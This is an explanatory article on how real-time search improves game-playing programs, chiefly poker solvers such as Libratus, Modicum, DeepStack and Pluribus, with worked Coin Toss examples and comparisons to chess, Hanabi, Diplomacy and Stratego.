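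The peer-reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), reported new matches in which Stockfish could now manage its own time. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, according to the Chess.com article *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. That is a score of 57.45%, or a lead of 52 Elo points. McGourty (2018) reports in *AlphaZero really is that good* that AlphaZero still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

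The handicap matches give a rough upper limit on how much strength the longer search added. If AlphaZero led by 52 points with equal time and still came out ahead with a tenth of the time, the extra time added less than 52 points against this opponent, provided the matches were otherwise alike. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added less than 16 points on average. Draws partly explain why the gain was so small, and diminishing returns may too.

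These results all compare more search with less. The 2017 preprint gives no rating for AlphaZero's network without search in chess, shogi or Go, so it doesn't show how much strength the program gained in chess and shogi by going from no search to a little. In AlphaGo, that step added 664 points with a single GPU.

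## Why is search harder in poker, and how do poker programs do it?

A Go or chess program can search forward from the position on the board and ignore the rest of the game, because the best move depends only on that position and what can follow it. This isn't true of poker. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player facing a bet doesn't know the exact position, because it includes the opponent's cards. The opponent's likely cards depend on what else the opponent could have done with them, such as folding or betting less, so the best reply depends on parts of the game that were never played.

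### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with Coin Toss, a two-player game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. She then either sells the coin or plays. Selling wins her $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and loses her $0.50 on average if it landed tails. If she plays, the second player guesses how the coin landed. She loses $1 if he guesses correctly and wins $1 if he guesses wrong.

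The table shows what she can earn against three ways of guessing, if she takes the better option each time.

| He guesses heads | Coin shows heads: sell / play | Coin shows tails: sell / play | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | **0.50** / −1 | −0.50 / **1** | $0.75 |
| never | 0.50 / **1** | **−0.50** / −1 | $0.25 |
| 25% of the time | 0.50 / 0.50 | −0.50 / −0.50 | $0 |

He can't do better than the last row, because she can always sell and average zero. If he guesses heads with probability q, her best average in dollars is the distance between q and 0.25, which is the exploitability of his strategy.

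Now suppose that tails is the lucky side, so that selling brings $0.50 with tails and −$0.50 with heads. His best strategy is then to guess heads 75% of the time, even though the options and payoffs after she plays are the same in both versions. A search that started from the guess would find two symmetrical options and no basis for choosing between 25% and 75%.

The example also shows that a poker program must choose probabilities as well as actions. A bluff works only if the player doesn't bluff too often, whereas a good move in Go stays good however often a player makes it.

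### The blueprint

One way to avoid the problem is to solve the whole game in advance. Researchers very nearly did this for heads-up limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10^13 decision points. No-limit hold'em is too large for this, so programs compute the blueprint from a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes two ways Libratus simplifies the game. The first is to include only a few bet sizes, mostly round fractions or multiples of the pot, since a bet of $101 calls for almost the same reply as a bet of $100. The second is to group similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, and treat each group as one hand. Libratus's blueprint kept every hand separate in the first two betting rounds. It sorted the 55 million possible hands of the third round into 2.5 million groups,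 and the 2.4 billion of the fourth into 1.25 million.

The standard way to solve the simplified game is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The program plays against itself many times, starting with random choices. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates what each other action would have won. An action's regret is the running total of what it would have won minus what the player's strategy won on average. The next time the player reaches that decision, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets. Suppose the player starts with equal probabilities, and folding would lose 1 big blind, calling would win 1 and raising would win 3. The average is 1, so the regrets are −2, 0 and 2, and the player will always raise next time. By then the opponent has learned to counter the raise, which now loses 2, while the other results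 stay the same. The regrets become −1, 3 and 2, so the player calls 60% of the time and raises 40%. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies played converges to a Nash equilibrium of the simplified game.

A program that plays the blueprint directly uses one strategy for all the hands in a group, even if the best play differs between them, and rounds each bet to the nearest size in the simplified game. Subgame solving is meant to correct both errors.

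### Unsafe subgame solving

The most obvious method is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, work out how likely each of her possible hands is, and solve the rest of the game from there in finer detail. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving, and the game Coin Toss shows why it is unsafe.

Suppose the first player's blueprint is to play 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. The second player's blueprint is to guess heads 50% of the time, guess tails 25% of the time, and forfeit 25% of the time, which pays the first player $1. Forfeiting is obviously a mistake, but a blueprint for a large game has mistakes too. Against this strategy, the first player does best to sell with heads and play with tails, which earns her $0.50 in each case.

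If she follows her blueprint, the probability that the coin shows heads after she plays is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50), or 60%. The second player's search therefore recommends always guessing heads, with an expected gain of $0.20. She can respond by playing only with tails, which raises her average from $0.50 to $0.75. The search corrected one mistake, the forfeits, but made his strategy more exploitable than the blueprint.

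The search's answer would be right if the 60% were fixed, but the first player can change that percentage as soon as she notices how he guesses.

### Re-solving with an opt-out payoff

A safe method guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Re-solving, the earliest safe method Brown and Sandholm discuss, adds a choice at the start of the subgame. The opponent can enter the subgame, or opt out and receive what she would have earned there by playing her best against the blueprint.

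In Coin Toss, the first player's opt-out payoffs are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails, which is what she would get on average by playing against the blueprint's guesses. The search starts from the coin's 50–50 odds, without assuming how often she plays with each side. If the second player always guessed heads, she would opt out with heads and enter with tails for $1. The search therefore looks for a strategy for him that leaves her no reason to enter with either side. Such a strategy always exists, because he can keep the blueprint.

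This makes the method safe, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. With the payoffs above, he can guess heads anywhere from 50% to 75% of the time, and the blueprint, including its forfeits, is also a solution. A later method, Maxmargin, compares how much each strategy lowers her subgame earnings with heads and with tails, and picks the strategy whose smaller reduction is largest. It has him guess heads 62.5% of the time and never forfeit, so if she plays, she earns $0.25 less than under the blueprint with either side of the coin. Her best average over the whole game falls from $0.50 to $0.375.

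### Reach subgame solving

Maxmargin still protects the second player more than necessary against a first player who plays with heads. Selling would earn her $0.50 and playing earns her less, so he can let playing with heads become more attractive, as long as it doesn't become better than selling. In exchange, he can defend better when she plays with tails.

Reach subgame solving uses this slack. The program finds each earlier point where the opponent passed up a better action, measures how much she lost by doing so, and adds that amount, called a gift, to her opt-out payoff. The hand 2♠7♥ is considered the worst starting hand in heads-up hold'em, and a player should fold it at once. Brown and Sandholm point out that earlier safe methods still protected against it in later rounds, which weakened their protection against hands the opponent might really hold.

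In Coin Toss, the gift is $0.50 with heads and nothing with tails, because playing was already the first player's best choice with tails. This makes both opt-out payoffs $0.50. Under Maxmargin, the second player then guesses heads half the time, and the first player's best average falls to $0.25.

The program has to share a gift between subgames because it may solve them independently. Suppose that, after the first player chooses to play, a second coin that both players can see sends them to one of two identical subgames. If the program changed only one of them, it could let her earnings there with heads rise by $1, because she reaches that subgame half the time and would gain $0.50 on average. If it made the same change in both, playing with heads would earn her $1, twice as much as selling. A gift can also shrink if selling leads to another subgame that the program would solve again, so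 Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on the gift's size for their strongest guarantee.

### Replacing guarantees with estimates

The opt-out payoffs described so far are what the opponent would earn by playing her best against the blueprint. If the blueprint is poor, these payoffs are high, and the search gains little by reducing her earnings much below them. Libratus instead used estimates of what she would earn against the best strategy available in the subgame.

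In Coin Toss, the opponent's correct values are $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, and the search uses these as her opt-out payoffs. She could then gain by playing with heads if the strategy guessed heads less than 25% of the time, or by playing with tails if it guessed heads more often than that. The search must therefore return the equilibrium strategy, which guesses heads exactly 25% of the time.

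| Method | Opt-out payoff, heads / tails | He guesses heads | Her best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | none | 50%, with 25% forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | none | 100% | $0.75 |
| Re-solving | 0 / 0.50 | 50% to 75% | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 0 / 0.50 | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Reach solving with Maxmargin | 0.50 / 0.50 | 50% | $0.25 |
| Correct equilibrium values | 0.50 / −0.50 | 25% | $0 |

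(The paper on safe and nested solving at one point gives the improved strategy as heads 75% of the time. By its own payoffs, that would cost the second player $0.50, and the right figure is 25%.)

In practice the equilibrium values are unknown, so a program uses estimates from the blueprint. Exploitability is then no longer guaranteed to stay at or below the blueprint's. However, Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, Maxmargin produces a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. This bound is useful because a blueprint can give good value estimates even when it plays badly. In one test game, a simplified version 0.02% of the full game's size produced rather exploitable strategies, but its estimate of the second player's expected winnings was 3.5 bb/100, close to the true figure of about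 3.7.

A search can also rely too heavily on the estimates. Suppose the opponent's estimated values are 1 with one hand and 10 with another. The program can choose a strategy that changes them to 0.99 and 9.99, or one that changes them to 1.01 and 0. The methods above reject the second because it exceeds one estimate by 0.01, although it is clearly better if the estimates are uncertain. Brown and Sandholm therefore tested a version that treats each opt-out payoff as a random quantity spread around the estimate. This version lowered exploitability in nearly all their tests.

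### Nested solving for unexpected bets

An opponent can bet $150 when the blueprint contains only bets of $100 and $200. Earlier programs rounded the bet to one of the known sizes. Rounding does little harm when the real bet is $101, but a response designed for $100 may be a poor one to $150.

Nested subgame solving treats the unexpected bet as the start of a new subgame and computes a reply to that exact amount. For each hand the opponent might hold, the opt-out payoff is the most she could have earned from an action in the blueprint. This is meant to keep her from gaining anything by choosing an unusual size. If she makes another unexpected bet later in the hand, the program solves again, using the last solution as its new blueprint. In a small test game, this method was less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding.

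Unsafe solving can't start directly after the unexpected bet, because the blueprint gives no probability for a bet it doesn't contain. The program has to go back to the decision before the bet, add the new bet size to the options and solve everything from there. If the bet was the first action of the hand, that means solving the entire game again.

Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onward, and earlier if the rest of the game was small enough. It treated every hand separately in those searches, so the blueprint's groups affected its later play only through the estimated values. It varied its bet sizes from hand to hand, which forced the human players to keep adapting. In the first two rounds, it usually followed the blueprint and rounded unexpected bets. Each night of its match against professionals, it computed replies to some of the first-round bet sizes that they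 had used most and that were furthest from any size in the blueprint.

### Stopping before the end of the hand

Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the early rounds. A Go program avoids this by stopping after some moves and using its value function to evaluate the position. In poker, this method fails even if the values are exactly right.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos show this in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose the first player chooses secretly, and then the second player chooses. Against an equilibrium opponent, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0 to the first player. If her search stops after her own choice and uses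 these values, all three options look equally good, and nothing in the search rules out always choosing rock. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every time.

The values are correct only as long as the opponent keeps to one strategy. Brown and colleagues therefore let the opponent make a final choice at the depth limit between several strategies for the rest of the game, called continuation strategies. Suppose one of them is the equilibrium strategy with the probability of paper multiplied by five. Its probabilities are about 15% rock, 77% paper and 8% scissors after rescaling to add up to 100%. Always choosing rock loses an average of 0.62 points a round against this strategy, so the search does better by mixing its choices.

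The opponent must choose the same continuation strategy in all situations that look the same to him. Otherwise he could pick the perfect reply to rock, paper and scissors separately, as if he had seen the other player's choice. With enough continuation strategies to choose from, any solution of the shortened game is part of an equilibrium of the full game. The number needed could be impossibly large, but even a few strategies give the opponent many combinations, because he chooses separately in each situation he can tell apart. Ten strategies and 100 such situations allow 10^100 combinations.

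Brown and colleagues built a heads-up program called Modicum on this idea. At the end of the first betting round, it offers the opponent ten continuation strategies. The first is the blueprint, and the program creates the others one at a time by approximating the opponent's best reply to its own latest solution. In the second round it offers four, which are the blueprint and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. In a test game, using only one continuation strategy left the program more exploitable than simply rounding the opponent's bet.

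### Values that depend on beliefs

DeepStack, the heads-up program from 2017, handled the depth limit differently. It searched at every decision and used a neural network to estimate the values at the limit. The network took in the visible cards and bets, along with the probability of each hand that each player might hold.

This helps in Coin Toss because the value of playing depends on what the second player believes about the coin. If he believes that it shows heads with probability p, he will guess the likelier side, and playing will be worth −|2p − 1| dollars to the first player on average. That is $0 when p is 50% and −$0.20 when p is 60%. Once the beliefs are part of the position, the value is well defined, and a network can learn to estimate it.

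The drawback is that the network requires a lot of computation. In heads-up hold'em it takes in more than 2,000 numbers and returns more than 1,000, because it handles each player's possible hands separately. The beliefs at the depth limit also change whenever the search changes its strategy. Brown and colleagues estimate that the program must therefore evaluate the limit about 500 times in one search, even with the best specialised algorithms, while Modicum needs each set of values only once. But Modicum needs a good blueprint before it can search, and a network that has learned values for all kinds of beliefs does not. ReBeL, which Facebook AI Research presented in 2020, takes advantage of this by learning its value network from self-play with search, much as AlphaGo Zero did, but with beliefs as part of each position.

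### Six players

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player no-limit hold'em, combines a coarse blueprint with depth-limited search. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of players, so searching from an early round to the end of the hand is infeasible. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that the depth limit probably reduced the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

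After the first round, the blueprint sorts each round's hands into only 200 groups. In the second round, a group contains 6,434 distinct situations on average. Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first round, where it treats every hand separately, and always searches from the second round onward.

A search begins with probabilities for every player's cards. Pluribus treats all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards as equally likely at the start of a hand. At the end of each round, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the strategy from its latest search or, if it has not yet searched, the blueprint. If that strategy always raises with one pair and raises 20% of the time with another, a raise multiplies the odds of the first pair relative to the second by five.

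Pluribus also tracks how its play would look to its opponents. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm give the example of a player who bets in some situation only with the best possible hand. Opponents could then fold whenever that player bet, and the hand would win little. Pluribus therefore works out how it would play every hand it could be holding, balances its bets across those hands, and then acts with the hand it has.

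In a search, Pluribus considers between one and six raise sizes. It treats each hand separately in the current round and sorts hands into 500 groups in each later round. If more than two players reach the second round, a search in that round stops at the start of the third round or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. Every remaining player, including Pluribus, then chooses among four continuation strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it, each of which multiplies the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five and then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that leans towards folding folds about 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. In Modicum only the opponent could choose, which made the program play too defensively.

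When an opponent makes a bet that the search did not include, Pluribus adds it and searches again from the start of the betting round, because the other players may have departed from their expected strategies at any point in the round. Pluribus keeps its own earlier choices fixed for the hand it actually holds. Otherwise the second search might be based on different earlier choices and produce a nonsensical next move.

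Several guarantees from the two-player case don't hold here. The search is a form of unsafe solving because it relies on beliefs about how the others played in earlier rounds, which can be wrong in the same way as the 60% in Coin Toss. Brown and Sandholm chose it because careful unsafe search tends to win more in practice than safe search. Unsafe search is also about four times faster in six-player poker, where players fold most hands immediately and the search can ignore them. Starting each search at the beginning of a round reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

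CFR, which computes both the blueprint and the searches, is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when there are more than two players. It still guarantees that, in the long run, the program does as well on average as the best single strategy in hindsight. It also learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponents do.

Even an exact equilibrium would not protect a player at a six-player table. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and takes a position from it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced, and some could do better by moving. This can't happen in two-player games where one side's gain is the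 other's loss, because equilibrium strategies computed separately still form an equilibrium together. For six players, Brown and Sandholm aimed instead to build a program that consistently beats strong human players.

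## How much did real-time search add to poker programs?

In the spring of 2015, four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon, and beat it by 9.1 bb/100. In January 2017 Libratus, from the same group, beat four specialists by 14.7 bb/100. Libratus searched from the third betting round onward, but it also differed from Claudico in many other ways, so the swing of almost 24 bb/100 doesn't measure the effect of search alone. Experiments that changed only the search found gains of roughly 2 to 7 bb/100 against other programs.

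### The matches against professionals

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the four split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them, so they had a reason to keep playing well even when the team was far behind. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards at two tables with the sides switched. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of a margin this large occurring by chance at 0.0002. Libratus also finished ahead of each player individually.

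Brown and colleagues report the result as 14.7 ± 7.7 bb/100, with a 95% margin of error. If results varied as much per hand in 2015, the margin for Claudico's shorter match would be 7.7 × √(120,000/80,000), or about 9.4. That is slightly more than the 9.1 bb/100 by which Claudico lost, so its defeat is just within the range that chance could explain. The swing between the matches is then about 24 ± 12 bb/100, a very rough figure that also leaves open what caused the swing.

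Claudico also searched during play, solving the last betting round with the unsafe method. Libratus started searching one round earlier, replied to exact bet sizes and mostly used safe methods. It also had a better blueprint, partly because of an algorithm that skipped unpromising actions and ran three times as fast. It extended that blueprint overnight during the match. The opponents differed too, since only Les and Kim played in both matches.

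DeepStack, whose value network takes beliefs as input, played 33 professionals online in late 2016. It won by 49 bb/100 over nearly 45,000 hands, more than three times Libratus's margin. Brown and Sandholm, who built the rival Libratus, point out that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up no-limit play, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the leading programs. Both points matter when comparing the margins. DeepStack can't be used to measure how much search adds, because it stores no complete strategy that it could play without searching.

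Pluribus played two kinds of six-player match in 2019. In one, a single copy played against five professionals, drawn each day from a pool of 13 who had each won at least a million dollars at poker. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. In the other, one human played against five copies that could not communicate with each other. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands in this format, and they lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Facing five copies gave a skilled player the best chance to find a weakness, because every opponent would share it.

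The standard errors in the 2019 paper on Pluribus are 2.5 and 1.5 bb/100, so the 95% margins are about 4.9 and 2.9. AIVAT, a statistical method that estimates how much of each result was due to luck and subtracts it, makes margins this small possible after 10,000 hands. Even so, the first result is only just distinguishable from zero. Pluribus searched in both formats, so neither match measures how much the search contributed.

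### The same blueprint with search on and off

A fair test keeps the blueprint and the opponent fixed and changes only the search. Brown and Sandholm ran one before Libratus met the professionals, against their earlier program Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Brown and colleagues ran another with their depth-limited program, Modicum, which played Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition. Both opponents look up their actions in a stored strategy instead of searching.

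The table gives win rates in bb/100 with 95% margins. A minus sign means that the version named on the left lost.

| Version | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus, blueprint only | −0.8 ± 1.5 | – |
| Libratus, blueprint with rare actions removed | 1.8 ± 2.1 | – |
| Libratus, nested solving with Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 5.9 ± 2.8 | – |
| Libratus, full nested solving | 6.3 ± 2.8 | – |
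| Modicum, blueprint only | −5.7 ± 1.3 | −1.1 ± 0.8 |
| Modicum, simple search | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −0.1 ± 1.5 |
| Modicum, full search | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 1.1 ± 0.9 |

Nested solving raised Libratus's result against Baby Tartanian8 by 7.1 bb/100, with a margin of about 3.2 if the errors in the results with and without it are independent. Full search raised Modicum's result by 6.3 ± 1.4 bb/100 against the same opponent and by 2.2 ± 1.2 bb/100 against Slumbot.

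The gain of 7 bb/100 was large by the standards of poker programs. Baby Tartanian8 had won its competition by beating the next two programs by 1.2 and 2.4 bb/100. Even so, an edge of 7 bb/100 takes many hands to show reliably. The margin in Libratus's match with the professionals implies that a single hand typically swings about 14 big blinds either way. With swings that large, a player with this edge is ahead 56% of the time after 1,000 hands, 70% after 10,000 and 95% after 100,000.

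Part of Libratus's gain was available without any search. Its stored strategy, the blueprint, gives small probabilities to some bad actions because the computation stopped before ruling them out. Removing these actions raised the blueprint's result against Baby Tartanian8 from −0.8 to 1.8 bb/100. Compared with that version, full nested solving added only 4.5 ± 3.5 bb/100. But removing the actions also makes the strategy more predictable, which an adaptive opponent could exploit. Baby Tartanian8 doesn't adapt, so these results wouldn't show that weakness.

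Nearly all of the gain came from Libratus playing the hands better, not from unusual bet sizes. Baby Tartanian8 rounds any bet size its strategy doesn't cover to one it does, which is a known weakness. To check whether this explained the gain, Brown and Sandholm tested a version of Libratus that used only the bet sizes Baby Tartanian8's strategy covered. It still won by 5.9 bb/100.

A blueprint designed to work with search is also not the best precomputed strategy for playing without it. Libratus's blueprint was coarse in the last two betting rounds, where the full program used it only to estimate values. A developer planning to play without search would have devoted more of the computation to those rounds. Baby Tartanian8 can stand in for such a program, since its developers computed its whole strategy in advance with similar computing resources. Libratus's blueprint roughly broke even against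 Baby Tartanian8, and the full program beat it by 6.3 bb/100. This suggests that the coarse late rounds account for little of the measured gain.

Modicum's results also show that the kind of search matters. The simple version gave each situation at the depth limit a single value, as if the opponent would follow the blueprint from then on. Against Baby Tartanian8, it accounted for 4.7 of the 6.3 bb/100 improvement. Giving the opponent several continuation strategies added the other 1.6 ± 0.9, which turned a narrow loss into a narrow win. Against Slumbot, the difference between the two versions was too small to distinguish from luck.

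The programs used very different amounts of computation. A core hour is one processor core running for an hour.

| Program | Computation in advance | During play |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | about 250,000 core hours | looks up its strategy |
| Baby Tartanian8 | about 2 million core hours | looks up its strategy |
| DeepStack | over 1 million core hours | searches on one GPU |
| Libratus | about 3 million core hours | searches on about 1,200 cores |
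| Modicum | 700 core hours | searches on 4 cores |
| Pluribus | 12,400 core hours | searches on 28 cores |

Against Baby Tartanian8, search added about as much to Modicum as to Libratus, although Modicum could run on a laptop and took an average of 20 seconds for an entire hand. Libratus needed a supercomputer, Bridges, both to compute its strategy and to play, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *CMU Group Describes "Superhuman" Poker AI in Science* (2017). Pluribus's blueprint, by contrast, would have cost under $150 to compute at 2019 cloud prices. Modicum had more room to improve than Libratus because its blueprint started about 5 bb/100 lower, and Brown and colleagues thought the finished Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus.

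In its second-round searches, Modicum estimated values by playing out sample hands with the stored strategies. In the first test with a small neural network making these estimates instead, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 1.1 ± 1.0 bb/100. With a larger network, it won by 0.2 ± 0.9 bb/100, but the average time per hand rose from 20 to 31 seconds.

### Against the worst possible opponent

Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot don't try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so these matches may understate how much search helps against an opponent that does. Exploitability measures how much a strategy can lose to such an opponent, and Brown and Sandholm measured it in three smaller versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds. The program re-solved the last betting round when play reached it. The table gives exploitability in bb/100, and lower is better.

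| Search in the last round | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 4.1 | 34.6 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 39.7 | 7.9 |
| Safe | 2.3 | 1.0 | 7.3 |

Safe search cut exploitability by a factor of more than four in every game. Unsafe search cut it further in the small two-round game, but in the large one it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as no search. Coin Toss illustrates the same danger, but the large two-round game is much closer to real poker. Libratus still used unsafe search once per hand, when it first reached the third round, and safe search after that.

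Search had the largest effect when the opponent could use a bet size missing from the blueprint. In a small test game, a program that rounded such bets had an exploitability of 146.5 bb/100, about twice what a player loses in heads-up hold'em by folding every hand. Nested safe solving lowered it to 11.9 bb/100. Professionals look for this kind of weakness, so search may well have added more to Libratus's win rate against them than the 7 bb/100 it added against Baby Tartanian8.

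In full hold'em, a program called Local Best Response can give a lower limit on a strategy's exploitability. It receives its opponent's complete strategy, calculates the exact probability of every hand the opponent could hold, and picks the best action under a simple assumption about the rest of the hand. Similar programs have beaten stored strategies by tens or hundreds of bb/100. Modicum, using search, beat one version of Local Best Response by 57 bb/100 and another by 138, although the second could choose among ten bet sizes missing from Modicum's blueprint. These wins don't prove that Modicum was hard to exploit, because Local Best Response could use only a few actions and a cleverer opponent might have found more weaknesses.

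### Hanabi and Diplomacy

Search has also improved fixed policies in cooperative games, not only in competitive ones like poker. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, exchange a limited number of hints and try to reach a joint score of 25. Lerer and colleagues added a search called SPARTA to a trained policy (*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, 2020). Before each move, SPARTA simulates the rest of the game for each option, with all players following the policy afterwards, and averages the results over the cards the player might hold. SPARTA raised the two-player score from 24.08 to 24.61.

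The policy was losing only 0.92 points per game, and search recovered more than half of that. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) called the combination of policy and search the best result at that time for copies of one program playing together.

A good policy has little room to improve in a game with a maximum score. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared SPARTA with a method that briefly retrains the policy for the current move, which isn't search in the strict sense because it changes weights. Each result used 2,000 games. In ordinary Hanabi, the paper found that extra planning could add little to an already excellent policy. In a harder variant with fewer hints, the retraining method clearly beat SPARTA. It could also look further ahead. Using SPARTA to plan one move for each of two players would require considering about 20^20 joint policies, whereas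 the retraining method could look three moves ahead for one player in 88 seconds.

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players command armies on a map of Europe and reveal their moves at the same time. In the no-press version, they can't talk to each other. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a program that learned a policy from human games and then searched one turn ahead, using the same family of regret-based methods as the poker programs. One copy with search, playing against six copies without it, took far more than an even one-seventh share of the points. The program ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

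### Stratego and the limits of the poker methods

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm, said in 2025 that the poker methods stop working when a game has too many hidden states. A poker subgame, as Brown and Sandholm define it, includes every combination of private cards consistent with what both players can see. In heads-up hold'em, there are 1,326 possible hands for one player and 1,225 for the other once the first hand is fixed. That makes about 1.6 million combinations, which is few enough for a computer to work through.

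Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the identity of an enemy piece only when the two sides' pieces fight. One side can set up its pieces in more than 10^33 ways, according to *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic. Both sides together have more than 10^66 possible setups. No program could store a value for each one, let alone recalculate every value hundreds of times in a single search.

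Google DeepMind (2022) avoided the problem with DeepNash, which learned a policy by playing against itself and used no tree search during games. DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which does search during games. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025) describes the program, and a paper in *Nature* followed in October 2026.

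In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. That is a score of 85%, or a lead of about 300 Elo points. It also won 39 games and lost two against top players at the world championship, according to the Argentine news site Infobae in *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

Ataraxos avoids the long list by sampling. According to chrisg777's (2025) notes on a lecture Sokota gave that November, a separate network predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces are likely to be. The program uses these predictions to fill in the board, lets its policy play on for a number of moves, and averages the evaluations of the resulting positions. It then shifts the policy's move probabilities towards the better options, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

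So Brown's remark holds for the methods he was talking about. Infobae reports that Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's developers, likewise said that techniques built for games like poker could not scale to Stratego. Search still worked in the larger game, but probably without the protection that safe poker search offers, because that protection depends on checking every hand the opponent might hold, and a sample can't cover them all. The predictions also come from self-play, so an opponent who arranges pieces in an unfamiliar way could in principle mislead the program. Niemeijer won one game in a match that lasted three weeks, which gave him time between games to look for such a weakness.

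It is harder to say how much strength the search gave Ataraxos. Comparing it with DeepNash doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the training changed too, as it did between Claudico and Libratus. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train. This took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus four days on four more for the network that predicts hidden pieces. Its developers estimate that DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices. Such a large saving suggests much better training methods, which may have produced a stronger policy even before search was added. The developers have also used the approach in the card games Hanabi and Dou dizhu, and in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego, where it beat three world champions.

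Work on Fog of War chess produced another way around the problem. Players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, so neither knows what the other can see. The poker methods start from what is common knowledge between the players, and Fog of War chess has very little of it. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) present Obscuro, a search-based program that beat the world's best human players. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they call this the largest zero-sum game in which search under hidden information has worked. Ataraxos seems to have made that claim out of date, at least if size means the number of arrangements a player can't rule out.

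Some programs now reach this level in games with hidden information by training alone. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy by plain self-play for seven days on four GPUs. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on the game's public ladder. Schmid had earlier helped build DeepStack, which searched at every decision.

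## Did 20 seconds of search in poker equal a 100,000-fold larger model?

At the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2024, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Noam Brown stuns TED AI conference* quotes him as saying that he "literally thought it was a bug." He had spent the first three years of his PhD making his poker models 100 times larger, and he soon realised that search would matter far more than that work.

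The published results behind this claim show a large benefit from search, but they come from a simplified form of poker. The factor of 100,000 is an extrapolation, and "model size" here does not mean the size of a neural network.

### Versions of the claim

Brown traces the idea to Claudico's defeat in 2015. In an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown*, he recalls that his program had played against itself for months but spent almost no time on its decisions in the match, while the professionals sometimes thought about a difficult call for up to five minutes. When he tested the effect of thinking time, even a little search improved play more than everything he had done to enlarge the precomputed strategy. In May 2024 he gave a lecture at the University of Washington, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, on the key role of search in poker, Go and Diplomacy, according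 to its announcement (Brown, 2024). The TED talk followed on 22 October, according to TED's *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*.

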